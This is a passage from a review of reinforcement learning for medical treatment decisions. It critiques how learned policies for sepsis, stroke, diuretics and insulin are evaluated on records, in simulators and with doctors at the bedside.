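| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
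| Disability corrected, no deterioration penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability corrected, deterioration penalty not corrected | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Disability at one year, corrected | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

The gain of 0.0069 equals about 0.04 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6. It was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not be significant after adjusting for the 14 rewards tried. The correction removed about half of the gain, and the interval then included zero. At one year the gain had disappeared.

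In the fourth row, Rhee corrected only one of the two parts of the reward, and the policy appeared significantly worse than the doctors. A team could therefore get a positive, null or negative result from the same patients and algorithm, depending on how it corrects the reward. Rhee presents the corrected reward as a stress test, not as an estimate of treatment benefit.

Two analyses that did not use RL also found little benefit. One fitted separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients, and its apparent benefit shrank by 75% after the same correction. The other examined further strokes in 32,583 patients and found no significant reduction for any of the three treatment comparisons.

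The study ends in a six-step checklist for a team that has found a positive result:

1. Score the policy by FQE. If the values from training are at least twice as high, don't interpret them alone.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the number of patients before relying on importance sampling.
3. Calculate an E-value for unrecorded confounders, and treat a high one as necessary but not sufficient.
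4. Correct the reward for each patient's initial prognosis and score the policy again.
5. Look for the same effect with methods that don't use RL.
6. Check whether the result is stable across subgroups, and treat subgroup findings as ideas for a trial.

Many studies would fail the second step alone. The sepsis policy that Gottesman and colleagues scored and Rhee's own policy both fell below 1%. Rhee also applied the list to three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician study, and found that none had reported FQE or corrected its reward.

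The third step is weaker than it looks in this study. Rhee calculated the E-value by dividing the policy's gain by its standard error and converting the result into a relative risk, so a very small gain can produce a very large E-value if it is estimated precisely. With the deterioration penalty in the reward, the E-value was 18.37 (a relative risk of about 9.4) for a gain of 0.06 points on the disability scale. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

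Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, wrote the paper alone and derived the checklist from one Korean registry. Nobody has validated the checklist elsewhere. The stroke problem was also a poor fit for RL because 98.3% of the recorded features stayed the same between the two decisions, so the policy had little new information to respond to. RL might help more with a condition that changes by the hour.

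### Checking whether the weights work

Importance weights are supposed to make groups of patients who received different treatments similar in their recorded measurements. Medical statisticians routinely check for this similarity, but RL researchers seldom do. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* applies the check to the standard sepsis problem.

The weights failed the paper's criterion. On the test data, they made the groups more alike than no weighting did for only the first two steps, and after that the groups became less alike. With fluid as the only treatment, the weights helped for four steps. Two common remedies, capping the largest weights and dividing the weights by their sum as weighted importance sampling does, seemed to restore the balance. This was an artefact, because both methods end up giving nearly the same result as no weights. Late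 in a stay, every weight has reached the cap, so capping counts all patients equally. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect because so few patients share a treatment sequence.

The audit can't show that the published sepsis results are biased, though. To pass, a difference must be below 0.25 standard errors, but chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.8 on average. The audit also requires groups with different treatment histories to have the same later measurements, which should differ because a vasopressor given at noon changes the blood pressure at four. The paper acknowledges that the check may be at fault rather than the sepsis studies. Its safer conclusion is that researchers have no working test of their weights for stays this long.

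### Reporting a range for treatments that doctors rarely gave

A policy's survival rate on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark depends on what the benchmark assumes about rare treatments. Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range for every policy, from its survival rate if rare treatments are fatal to its survival rate if they work as well as the average common treatment. The upper end is a limit only if rare treatments are no better than common ones.

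One policy is then certain to beat another if the lower end of its range is above the other's upper end. For example, the researchers trained two versions of a method that favours commonly recorded treatments. They barred the first from using rare treatments, and its survival rate is 80.3% under any assumption. The second has a 13% chance of using a rare treatment at some point in a stay, and its range is 70.5% to 80.2%. The first version therefore wins narrowly. The order would reverse if rare treatments raised the second version's survival 0.2 percentage points above the top of its range. If they always saved the patient, its survival would be 83.8%.

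Most comparisons on the benchmark are this fragile. Among pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments, assuming that those treatments had no hidden benefit raised the share of settled comparisons from 6.6% to 46.3%. Half of the comparisons that needed this assumption no longer held once rare treatments had 9% of their largest possible benefit. Without the assumption, no policy could be shown to beat the doctors or even the random policy.

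Alif and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate every policy's true value. When they used the simulator's true probabilities for common treatments, none of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those probabilities from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, 10.6% were wrong. When they also removed diabetes status from the patient state, 43.7% were wrong. The ranges account only for rare treatments, so an unrecorded illness can still make a confident ranking little better than chance.

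Their reporting protocol has four steps. Researchers should report the full range for each policy and the chance that it uses a rare treatment. They should separate comparisons that need no assumption from those that need one, and state how much hidden benefit would overturn the second group. Benchmark publishers should release both ways of filling the gaps, with the counts behind them. Finally, errors from estimation and from the definition of states need their own limits. This last step is the hardest. In their own test on 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, the statistically valid limits covered nearly every possible value and did not settle any comparison.

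### Baselines that should lose

An easier check is to score policies that nobody would want to use. *Position* compares RL algorithms with four such policies: choosing doses at random, never giving either drug, always giving the maximum dose, and alternating between the last two. If never giving either drug scores higher than the doctors' decisions, the most likely explanation is a faulty score. The AI Clinician's own plots showed this pattern.

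Luo and colleagues also included a network trained only to copy the doctors. Its score should be close to the doctors' own, so including it helps check whether the scoring is credible and whether RL improves on imitation. They scored ten policies using nine evaluation measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients. Random policies scored better than RL in some of those combinations. Readers can't notice this when a paper reports only one measure and one reward and leaves out the baselines.

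The three rewards, which come from the medical literature or resemble published ones, give the same patient very different scores. The AI Clinician's is the simplest and counts only survival or death. Another adds 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death, with small adjustments along the way. It subtracts about 1.5 points for a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate and 0.125 for a one-point rise in the organ-failure score. It is hard to see why a doctor would consider the lactate rise twelve times as bad.

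The last reward subtracts an early-warning score, scaled from 0 to 1, at every step, and one more point if the patient dies. A patient who survives 13 steps with an average score of 0.2 loses 2.6 points, while a patient who dies at the first step loses at most 2. An algorithm that maximised this reward could therefore favour a quick death over two days of moderate illness followed by recovery. Luo and colleagues introduced the reward partly to avoid tuning weights, but it still weights death against illness, and the weight on death is too low.

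### A pipeline that tries to avoid these errors

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, combined several of these precautions in one procedure called PROP-RL. They tried it on loop diuretics, which make the kidneys remove salt and water. Doctors give these drugs to patients who are short of breath because of fluid in the lungs, but differ widely on when to start and stop them.

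The records covered 36,570 admissions to Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, between 2015 and 2019. The patients were adults who came through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen on the first day. The policy decides each day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic. Each day runs from 6 a.m. to 6 a.m. because doctors do their rounds soon after six. The state comes from the previous day's window, so it precedes the treatment decision.

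Lee and colleagues learned the policy from the 2015–2018 admissions in five steps:

1. They split the data at random into training and validation sets, in ten different ways.
2. For each split they defined candidate sets of patient states, with between 20 and 160 states in each.
3. They estimated how often doctors gave the drug in each state.
4. They trained policies that avoid treatments doctors seldom chose and that count uncertainty against a treatment. They picked the settings that did best across all ten splits, and retrained on the full data.
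5. They scored the final policy once, on the 6,805 admissions from 2019.

The policy also makes no recommendation in states where neither choice made much difference to the estimated outcome, leaving the decision to the doctor. This keeps the policy close to the records and spares doctors unnecessary alerts. When the researchers left this precaution out, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data. When they kept it but relied on a single split and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, above the doctors' 6.2%.

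The final policy has 60 states. It defers to the doctor in 36 of them and recommends what most doctors already did in 22. In the other two it always recommends a diuretic, which doctors gave only about a third of the time.

| | All 2019 admissions (6,805) | Admissions that reached one of the two states (2,152) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mortality under doctors | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
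| Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

These numbers are far more believable than the AI Clinician's because the effect is modest, the effective sample size is nearly half of the test set, and three other estimators gave similar improvements. The overall result is still borderline because the p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided interval just includes zero.

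Nearly all of the estimated gain comes from the two states where the policy contradicts most doctors. Lowering mortality by 1.6 percentage points among the 2,152 admissions in those states would mean about 34 fewer deaths, and lowering it by 0.5 points among all 6,805 admissions would mean about 35. So the study makes one narrow suggestion, that doctors should give these patients diuretics more often. The patients are older than average, at about 69, and have mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain the doctors' caution.

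Lee and colleagues argue that the patients may still benefit because they have high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when excess fluid strains the heart. This argument is stronger for the first state, where BNP averaged 540, than for the second, where it averaged 406, close to the average of 397 for all patients.

The larger reduction also has a selection problem. An admission enters the group of 2,152 if the patient reaches one of the two states at any time during the stay. That depends partly on earlier treatment and on surviving long enough, which may be why mortality in this group was lower than average even though the patients were older. A cleaner analysis would follow patients from the time they first enter one of the states.

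Unrecorded information could also explain the gain. Among patients with weak kidneys, a doctor may give the diuretic to one with swollen legs and withhold it from one with signs of dehydration. If the records omit these signs and the dehydrated patient was more likely to die anyway, the diuretic would appear to have lowered the risk of death. Lee and colleagues used 243 features, chosen with a clinician's help, to reduce this bias, and acknowledge that some may remain. The main article reports no E-value and no correction of the reward for initial severity.

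The policy is also too crude to use as it stands. It doesn't set doses, cover other drugs or make decisions between one morning and the next, and all the data come from one hospital. Lee and colleagues see retrospective evaluation as a way to find policies worth studying prospectively, and write that a deployable version would need finer-grained decisions and more data.

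## Simulated patients: what a result in a computer model can show

Lee and colleagues could only estimate the effects of their diuretic policy, because nobody had treated a patient with it. In a simulator, the patient is a set of equations, so researchers can run a policy from start to finish and observe the result, but they seldom do. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* includes a review of 50 studies of offline RL in health care from 2016 to 2026. Two used a simulated environment, three tested their policies in people, and the other 45 relied on historical records alone.

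### How a virtual patient works

The best-established simulator is for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin. Patients take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to a coma within hours. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Even rapid-acting insulin takes 90 to 120 minutes to reach its full effect, so each dose has to allow for later changes in glucose. This delay is why the problem attracts RL researchers.

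Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator. It consists of 13 differential equations for glucose, insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. The inputs are meals and insulin, and the output is blood glucose over time. In simplified form, the equation for glucose in the blood is a balance of what enters and what leaves:

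$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \text{from the gut} + \text{from the liver} - \text{into the tissues} - \text{into the urine}$$

Insulin reduces the amount of glucose the liver releases and increases the amount the tissues take up. Each virtual patient has 36 parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts and how fast the stomach empties. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* explains that the developers created 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by drawing these parameters from distributions that describe people with the disease.

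To test a dosing policy, researchers link the virtual patient to models of a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. The sensor model produces a glucose reading with some error, the policy chooses a dose, and the pump model delivers it. The equations then calculate the patient's glucose at the next reading, and the cycle repeats. Simulating one day takes less than two seconds.

### What US regulators accepted

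In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, in which software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump. Three months later, it approved a human trial on the basis of simulated tests alone, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. The FDA's acceptance of the simulator covers only the step before human trials. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review by another of the developers, describes simulation as "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

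RL papers don't always make this distinction. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, published in 2026, cites the FDA's approval and says the simulator has "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". Its experiments, like those in many RL studies, used Simglucose, an open-source Python version with 30 virtual patients.

Comparisons with real patients have repeatedly exposed gaps in the simulator. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that early closed-loop trials found hypoglycaemia, the most immediate danger of the treatment, much more often in patients than the simulator had predicted. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe a revised version with a better model of glucose at low levels and of the glucagon response.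 The first paper's title indicates that the simulated glucose curves then matched those from a clinical trial.

The revised version still produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* by letting insulin sensitivity vary over the day, based on clinical data. The simulator also leaves out exercise (*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*). Another group built a virtual population that includes exercise. To check it, they created a virtual twin of each of 20 real patients and compared the twins' time in the target range with the patients'.

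### Insulin at mealtimes

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to choose the insulin dose for each meal. They compared it with the formula that standard dose calculators use:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{ICR}} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{\text{ISF}} - \text{insulin still active}$$

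ICR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and ISF is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose someone with an ICR of 10 and an ISF of 40 eats 60 g of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 200, their target is 120, and one unit from the last dose is still active. The calculator gives 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. The learned policy multiplies each of the three terms by a number between 0.2 and 2. With multipliers of 1.2, 0.8 and 1, it would give 7.2 + 1.6 − 1 = 7.8 units.

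The policy first learned by trial and error on an average virtual patient. It then adapted to each of 10 adults and 10 adolescents over 180 simulated days, and Zhu and colleagues tested it for 90 more. They varied the times and sizes of meals, the patients' errors in counting carbohydrates, and insulin sensitivity.

| Share of time with glucose | Adults: calculator | Adults: learned policy | Adolescents: calculator | Adolescents: learned policy |
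|---|---|---|---|---|
| In range (70–180 mg/dL) | 74.1% | 80.9% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Below 70 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Above 180 | 20.2% | 17.0% | 38.5% | 34.1% |

For the adults, time with low glucose fell from about 79 minutes a day to 27. Time in range also rose, so the policy did not simply replace low glucose with high glucose.

But the calculator's settings stayed fixed, while the policy was trained on six months of data from each patient. A diabetes clinic would normally adjust the settings over that time, so some of the gain may come from personal adjustment that doesn't require RL. The improvements in time in range were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the p-value accounts only for variation among virtual patients, not for errors in how the equations represent real ones. Zhu and colleagues warn that simulators may overestimate the benefit, since sensor faults, exercise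 and illness also affect real patients. They also acknowledge that six months of training may be hard to arrange in practice.

A simulator at least calculates what a new dose would do, but Taku, Gupta and Singhal trained an insulin policy on eight weeks of records from 12 people in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (June 2026). Nobody received the recommended doses, so the results depend on predicted glucose. They report a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL, with glucose in range 64% of the time, and conclude that the policy doses effectively while minimising the risk of high and low glucose.

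Those two figures suggest the opposite. If they describe the same glucose values, glucose can have been above 180 for at most about 20% of the time, because otherwise the mean would be higher than 80. It must then have been below 70 for at least 16% of the time, or nearly four hours a day. Zhu and colleagues' virtual adults spent 5.5% of their time below 70 with an ordinary calculator.

### Training on resampled records, then treating virtual patients

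A simulator gives a policy's true value for its virtual patients, so researchers can use it to check the methods that other studies apply to hospital records. In the 2026 resampling study, Thomas Frost, Hrisheekesh Vaidya and Steve Harris of University College London tested resampling, the practice of dividing records into fixed time steps, which 43 of the 50 studies in their review used.

They first measured what resampling does to real records, using 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Staff took a median of 14 minutes to raise the insulin when glucose was too high, and 8 minutes to reduce or stop it when glucose was too low. If a nurse measures high glucose at 13:10 and raises the insulin at 13:24, both events fall in the same 4-hour window, from 12:00 to 16:00. If the state comes from the previous window, when glucose was normal, the resampled data show an insulin increase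 at normal glucose, followed by high glucose.

Taking the state from the previous window avoids the time-alignment error found in sepsis studies, but it can put a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it in the wrong order. This happened to more than 70% of these pairs, even with 1-hour windows.

The simulated trial used 30 virtual patients, with 18 for training, 6 for choosing settings and 6 for the final test. The task was to adjust a continuous insulin infusion for 48 hours. The time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours, to imitate the irregular timing of real care. An RL policy that learned directly in the simulator made the treatment decisions in place of a doctor. The researchers chose a version that performed at about 70–80% of its best, so that its decisions were competent but left room for improvement, and recorded 10 million steps of its care.

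They then made several versions of the same data. One kept the natural timing, another treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision even when the infusion had not changed, and the others averaged the data over 2-hour or 4-hour windows. On each version, they trained conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning (another cautious offline method), and a network that imitates the recorded decisions, with 50 training runs for each combination. They then ran the trained policies in the simulator on the six test patients.

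Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when they learned from data with natural timing. Their results worsened with 10-minute steps, then further with 2-hour windows and again with 4-hour windows, the usual choice in sepsis research. Every policy trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and the loss relative to natural timing reached 60%. Nearly all runs of the imitation policy trained on averaged data ended early because glucose had fallen below 10 mg/dL or risen above 600.

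In a preprint of the study, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, propose three mechanisms:

1. Averaging creates patient histories that never happened. It can hide dangerous readings, merge several decisions into one, and reverse cause and effect.
2. Fixed steps give the policy false expectations about timing. A policy trained on 10-minute steps may give a large dose because it expects to correct it soon, but the next decision may be two hours away.
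3. Errors accumulate when a policy makes many decisions. If the data present a two-hour infusion as twelve separate choices, the policy has twelve chances to move the patient into a condition that it never saw in training.

Standard off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. On the averaged data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved in the simulator. A team with only the records would have seen a large predicted improvement over current care and might have used it to justify a trial. On the data with natural timing, FQE's predictions were reasonably accurate.

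That accuracy may not carry over to hospitals. The simulated doctor based its decisions on glucose, insulin, meals and time of day, all recorded in the data, so there was no unmeasured confounding. The experiment isolates the harm from resampling, and a hospital dataset could also have confounding.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and including their length in the calculation. The target for Q-learning then becomes

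$$y = r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where Δt is the number of 10-minute steps until the next decision, r is the reward collected in the meantime, and V(s′) is the value of the state the patient has reached by then. With γ at 0.99, the algorithm multiplies future value by 0.94 after a one-hour gap and by 0.89 after a two-hour gap.

They also acknowledge several limits. Their intervals were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The virtual patients had only a few measurements, so averaging may have lost more information than it would in a hospital dataset with dozens. They did not test algorithms that learn a model of the patient, as the AI Clinician did.

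### Simulators fitted to hospital records

The UVA/Padova equations represent known physiology, and the developers calibrated the most recent version with a test meal containing tracers, which let researchers follow glucose through the body. For sepsis, teams have often fitted simulators to hospital records instead, as with ICU-Sepsis and the model used to learn the AI Clinician's policy.

A fitted simulator inherits any confounding in the records. In the earlier example of the useless drug, unrecorded severity made the drug look harmful, with mortality of 42% among patients who received it and 18% among those who didn't. A simulator fitted to those records would reproduce both figures. An algorithm could then treat a million simulated patients at random, which would remove confounding in a real trial, and the drug would still appear to increase mortality because the simulated response to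 it is wrong.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method starts from simplified physiological equations and adds a neural network trained to correct the difference between their predictions and the records. The combined model predicts a patient's state after any length of time, so policies can choose when to act as well as what dose to give. The paper covers sepsis, using records from the Boston database, and acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. The hypotension model was trained on an artificial dataset modelled on the Boston records, so it did not learn directly from real patients' data.

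Wang and colleagues trained policies at three levels of personalisation. One policy learned from a model of the whole population, a second from a model of similar patients, and a third from a model of the individual patient. They tested all three on the individual models of 10 patients with hypotension:

| Policy and timing of decisions | Time with mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg or more | Mean lactate (mmol/L) |
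|---|---|---|
| Population, fixed | 52.7% | 3.6 |
| Population, chosen by the policy | 53.6% | 3.6 |
| Similar patients, fixed | 76.6% | 3.2 |
| Similar patients, chosen by the policy | 61.8% | 4.0 |
| Individual, fixed | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Individual, chosen by the policy | 96.3% | 1.9 |

A real hospital could not achieve the 96.3% figure, because Wang and colleagues fitted the individual model to the patient's whole recorded stay, including events a doctor would not yet have seen. They therefore call the model an "oracle reference". They also trained and ran the policy on that same model. The policy for similar patients uses some of this information too, since the researchers grouped patients by comparing their individual models. Only the population policy could be used directly on a new patient, and it kept blood pressure high enough little more than half the time. The team acknowledges that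 personalising treatment from a short history remains an open problem.

The blood pressure measure also uses only the lower limit of the 65–80 mm Hg target, so a policy that raised pressure far too high would get a perfect score. Results varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 27 to 39 percentage points for every policy in the table except the last. The main results compare learned policies with one another, not with the treatment doctors gave.

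### Adding noise, missing data and differences between patients

Algorithms often perform better on a simplified simulated task than on a more realistic one. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulated chemotherapy, radiotherapy, glucose control and sepsis treatment, then added measurement noise, missing data and differences in how patients absorb and respond to drugs. Noise and patient variation reduced performance by varying amounts, and some algorithms never settled on a stable policy. Giving the algorithms past measurements, which should help when single readings are unreliable, did not consistently improve the results.

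The sepsis experiments in *MedGym* show how much differences between patients can matter. Across 70 test patients, the average organ-failure score, where lower is better, was 8.0 under the population policy and 6.4 under the individual policy with fixed timing. Letting the policy choose when to act lowered the average score at all three levels of personalisation. However, in two of the three cases it slightly reduced the share of time that lactate stayed below the safety limit, which a benchmark with a single score would not have shown.

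Wang and colleagues also trained offline methods on a fixed set of simulated records and tested them on 10 patients. A standard deep Q-network did about as well with a policy for similar patients as with a separate policy for each patient, while a more cautious method improved only with separate policies. Neither method achieved a lower final organ-failure score than the policy that had generated its training data.

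Zhiyao Luo's Oxford thesis, *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record*, compared RL with large language models on simulated diabetes control. Luo also led the work on DTR-Bench. The language models received clinical knowledge only through their instructions, and they sometimes matched or outperformed RL. They also recommended unsafe doses and confused units, which is especially dangerous in diabetes because the two common units for glucose differ by a factor of 18.

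### Ruling out a policy and showing that it works

Simulation is best suited to finding dangerous policies before anyone uses them. Researchers can cut off the sensor's signal, add a large calibration error or have the virtual patient eat without telling the system, as *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes. Some of these situations would be unethical to create in people, and others are too rare for a small trial to include. If a policy drives virtual patients to a glucose of 10 mg/dL, as the imitation policy may have done in the resampling experiment, a hospital has good reason to reject it without a human trial.

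An agent's average score can hide some of its failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes software agents trained to question simulated patients before deciding what to do. It lists failures that such tests can reveal, including acting too early and doing better on average but worse on rare cases with severe consequences. The paper states that its setup supports conclusions about how the agents learn, but not about clinical efficacy.

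Researchers can also use simulation to compare algorithms under identical conditions, which hospital records do not allow. The ranking applies to that simulator, though, and may change when researchers add patient variation or adjust the timing of decisions.

Good results in a simulator are much weaker evidence than bad ones. A policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator's equations, and testing it on the same equations won't reveal this. Even a perfect diabetes simulator only predicts glucose, a surrogate for the eye, kidney and heart disease that patients want to avoid. Time spent with low glucose is closer to a direct harm, but the 2008 simulator predicted it incorrectly.

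*DiabAgent* (2026), which tested an insulin-dosing agent in another simulator, states that the gap between simulated and real physiology limits what its results show about patients. The research team plans to narrow this gap by modeling each person's physiology from their own sensor and pump data, then checking the model against data they have held back. That check can confirm that the model predicts a person's glucose under their usual doses, but the effect of the different doses a new policy would give remains unknown until the person receives them.

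## Bedside studies without a randomised comparison

Few learned policies reach the bedside. Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, searched five databases up to March 2022 for studies of RL in intensive care. From 1,033 articles they kept 36 and graded how close each system was to clinical use. Thirty described prototypes or models, and six were validation studies. Every article reported that the algorithm made better decisions than doctors, but based this on old records, and none demonstrated better outcomes for patients. Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all 36, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their policies.

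The review by Frommeyer and colleagues covers studies from all of medicine up to the end of 2024. It includes 46 studies from 1,594 search results and did not formally assess each study's risk of bias. Some of its summaries could suggest that doctors had used the policies. For instance, it reports that RL "significantly reduced ICU mortality" in a study of corticosteroid doses based on 23,106 admissions, and it gives a 97.81% survival rate for a sepsis policy tested on the Boston records. Both results are estimates from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way, and the 97.81% survival rate deserves the same suspicion as the AI Clinician's score.

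### Propofol in volunteers

*Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore et al., 2014) describes an early test of an RL controller on people. The controller gave volunteers propofol, an intravenous sedative, and adjusted the infusion to keep their bispectral index near a target. This index is calculated from the brain's electrical activity, and it is close to 100 in someone who is awake and falls as sedation deepens.

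The problem suits RL much better than sepsis does. Propofol acts quickly and the index updates continuously, so the controller soon gets feedback on whether a dose was too high or too low. But the study had no control group. Moore and colleagues compared the controller's accuracy and stability with figures other researchers published for their own systems, and found that RL did better. Those systems had treated different people under different conditions, and a volunteer is easier to keep sedated than a patient whose surgeon is about to make an incision. The bispectral index is also a surrogate outcome. The study showed that an RL controller could hold it steady in a person, but not that doing so improves recovery from an operation.

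### Shadow mode and the AI Clinician in NHS hospitals

Testing of a sepsis system can't start with healthy volunteers, so the system usually first runs on current patients in shadow mode. The software produces recommendations from live data, but the treating team doesn't see them, so it can't harm or help the patient.

Running the software silently, in shadow mode, can expose problems that are not visible in historical records. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample from the man with pneumonia at 15:40 and the laboratory reports his lactate at 16:25. A historical dataset that files the result under the sampling time will include it in his state at 16:00, but software at the bedside would not have it yet. Shadow mode can also show whether the advice still looks sensible in a different country and decade, which is uncertain for the AI Clinician because its training records end in 2012. But neither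 shadow mode nor old records can show how a patient would have responded to a dose that the doctor did not give.

In March 2022 the AI Clinician's developers registered an evaluation at two trusts of the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes two stages with a planned total of 15 patients. In the first, the software would run in shadow mode, and the team would compare its recommendations with the doses patients received. In the second, doctors would see the recommendations, and the team would assess whether they found the tool acceptable and whether it worked technically.

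According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the team planned to ask experienced intensive-care doctors what doses they would give before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. The doctors would also rate the suggestion on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team would record how often the necessary data were available, how long the software took to respond and how often it failed. The team would also collect hourly organ-failure scores and deaths, but 15 patients are far too few to show an effect on either.

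The entry excludes patients for whom doctors had ruled out vasopressors and those unlikely to survive 24 hours. This should remove many of the comfort-care patients who may have distorted the training records. The entry also gives an estimate that the AI Clinician could cut sepsis mortality by 10% in relative terms, saving more than 1,000 lives a year in the UK. This is much smaller than the halving of mortality implied by the 2018 score, but it is still based on patient records.

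Imperial College London's follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was meant to bring the software to the bedside. According to XP2, off-duty doctors in the earlier evaluation reviewed batches of patient data with the identities removed. In XP2, the software would run in real time on dedicated computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. The planned 64 participants include both doctors and patients, and all the patients would be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis.

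After each use, the doctor would say whether the dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The last question helps distinguish mild disagreement from a belief that the dose is dangerous. The stated purpose was to prepare for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes.

By December 2026 the team appears not to have published findings from either study, so there is still no public evidence on how patients fare when their doctors see the AI Clinician's advice. According to Syfrah, the first study should have ended in August 2024 and XP2 in June 2023, and the status of both is unknown. The developers last updated the first study's entry in October 2023, when Imperial's hospitals were recruiting and University College London's were not. They last updated the XP2 entry in February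 2023, the month the study was due to start.

### What doctors do with the advice

The same group has published experiments on doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor worked through 16 cases from a pool of 24. In some cases the screen showed only the patient's data. In others it also showed what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those doses with an explanation listing the measurements that had influenced them most.

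The researchers measured how far prescriptions moved from those of doctors who saw the same patient without any added information.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (mL/hour) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

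For a 70 kg man, 0.05 µg/kg/min is 3.5 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, and 90 mL an hour is 360 mL over one of the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps. Both amounts are large enough to matter, but the measure counts higher and lower doses alike as a shift, so part of each figure is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. In the row for other doctors' doses, a shift of 70 mL an hour was far from statistically significant, which suggests how large that part may be.

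Explanations made no clear difference. Doctors who rated them as useful were no more likely to follow the explained suggestions, and several commented that the listed measurements did not make physiological sense. Doctors' years of experience and attitudes to AI hardly predicted whether they would follow the advice.

Prescriptions also varied less between doctors when the suggested dose was lower than the dose unaided doctors gave, and more when it was higher. The AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor than doctors give, so showing its advice on a ward could make vasopressor doses vary more.

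No one knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment shows that the advice influences doctors but not whether it improves their decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 on average, and consultants, the most senior grade, rated theirs at 2.16. The doctors considered evidence from randomised trials more important than observational evidence for deciding whether to use one.

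### Doctors facing unsafe advice

If doctors follow software, they may also follow its mistakes. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this on a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, 38 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

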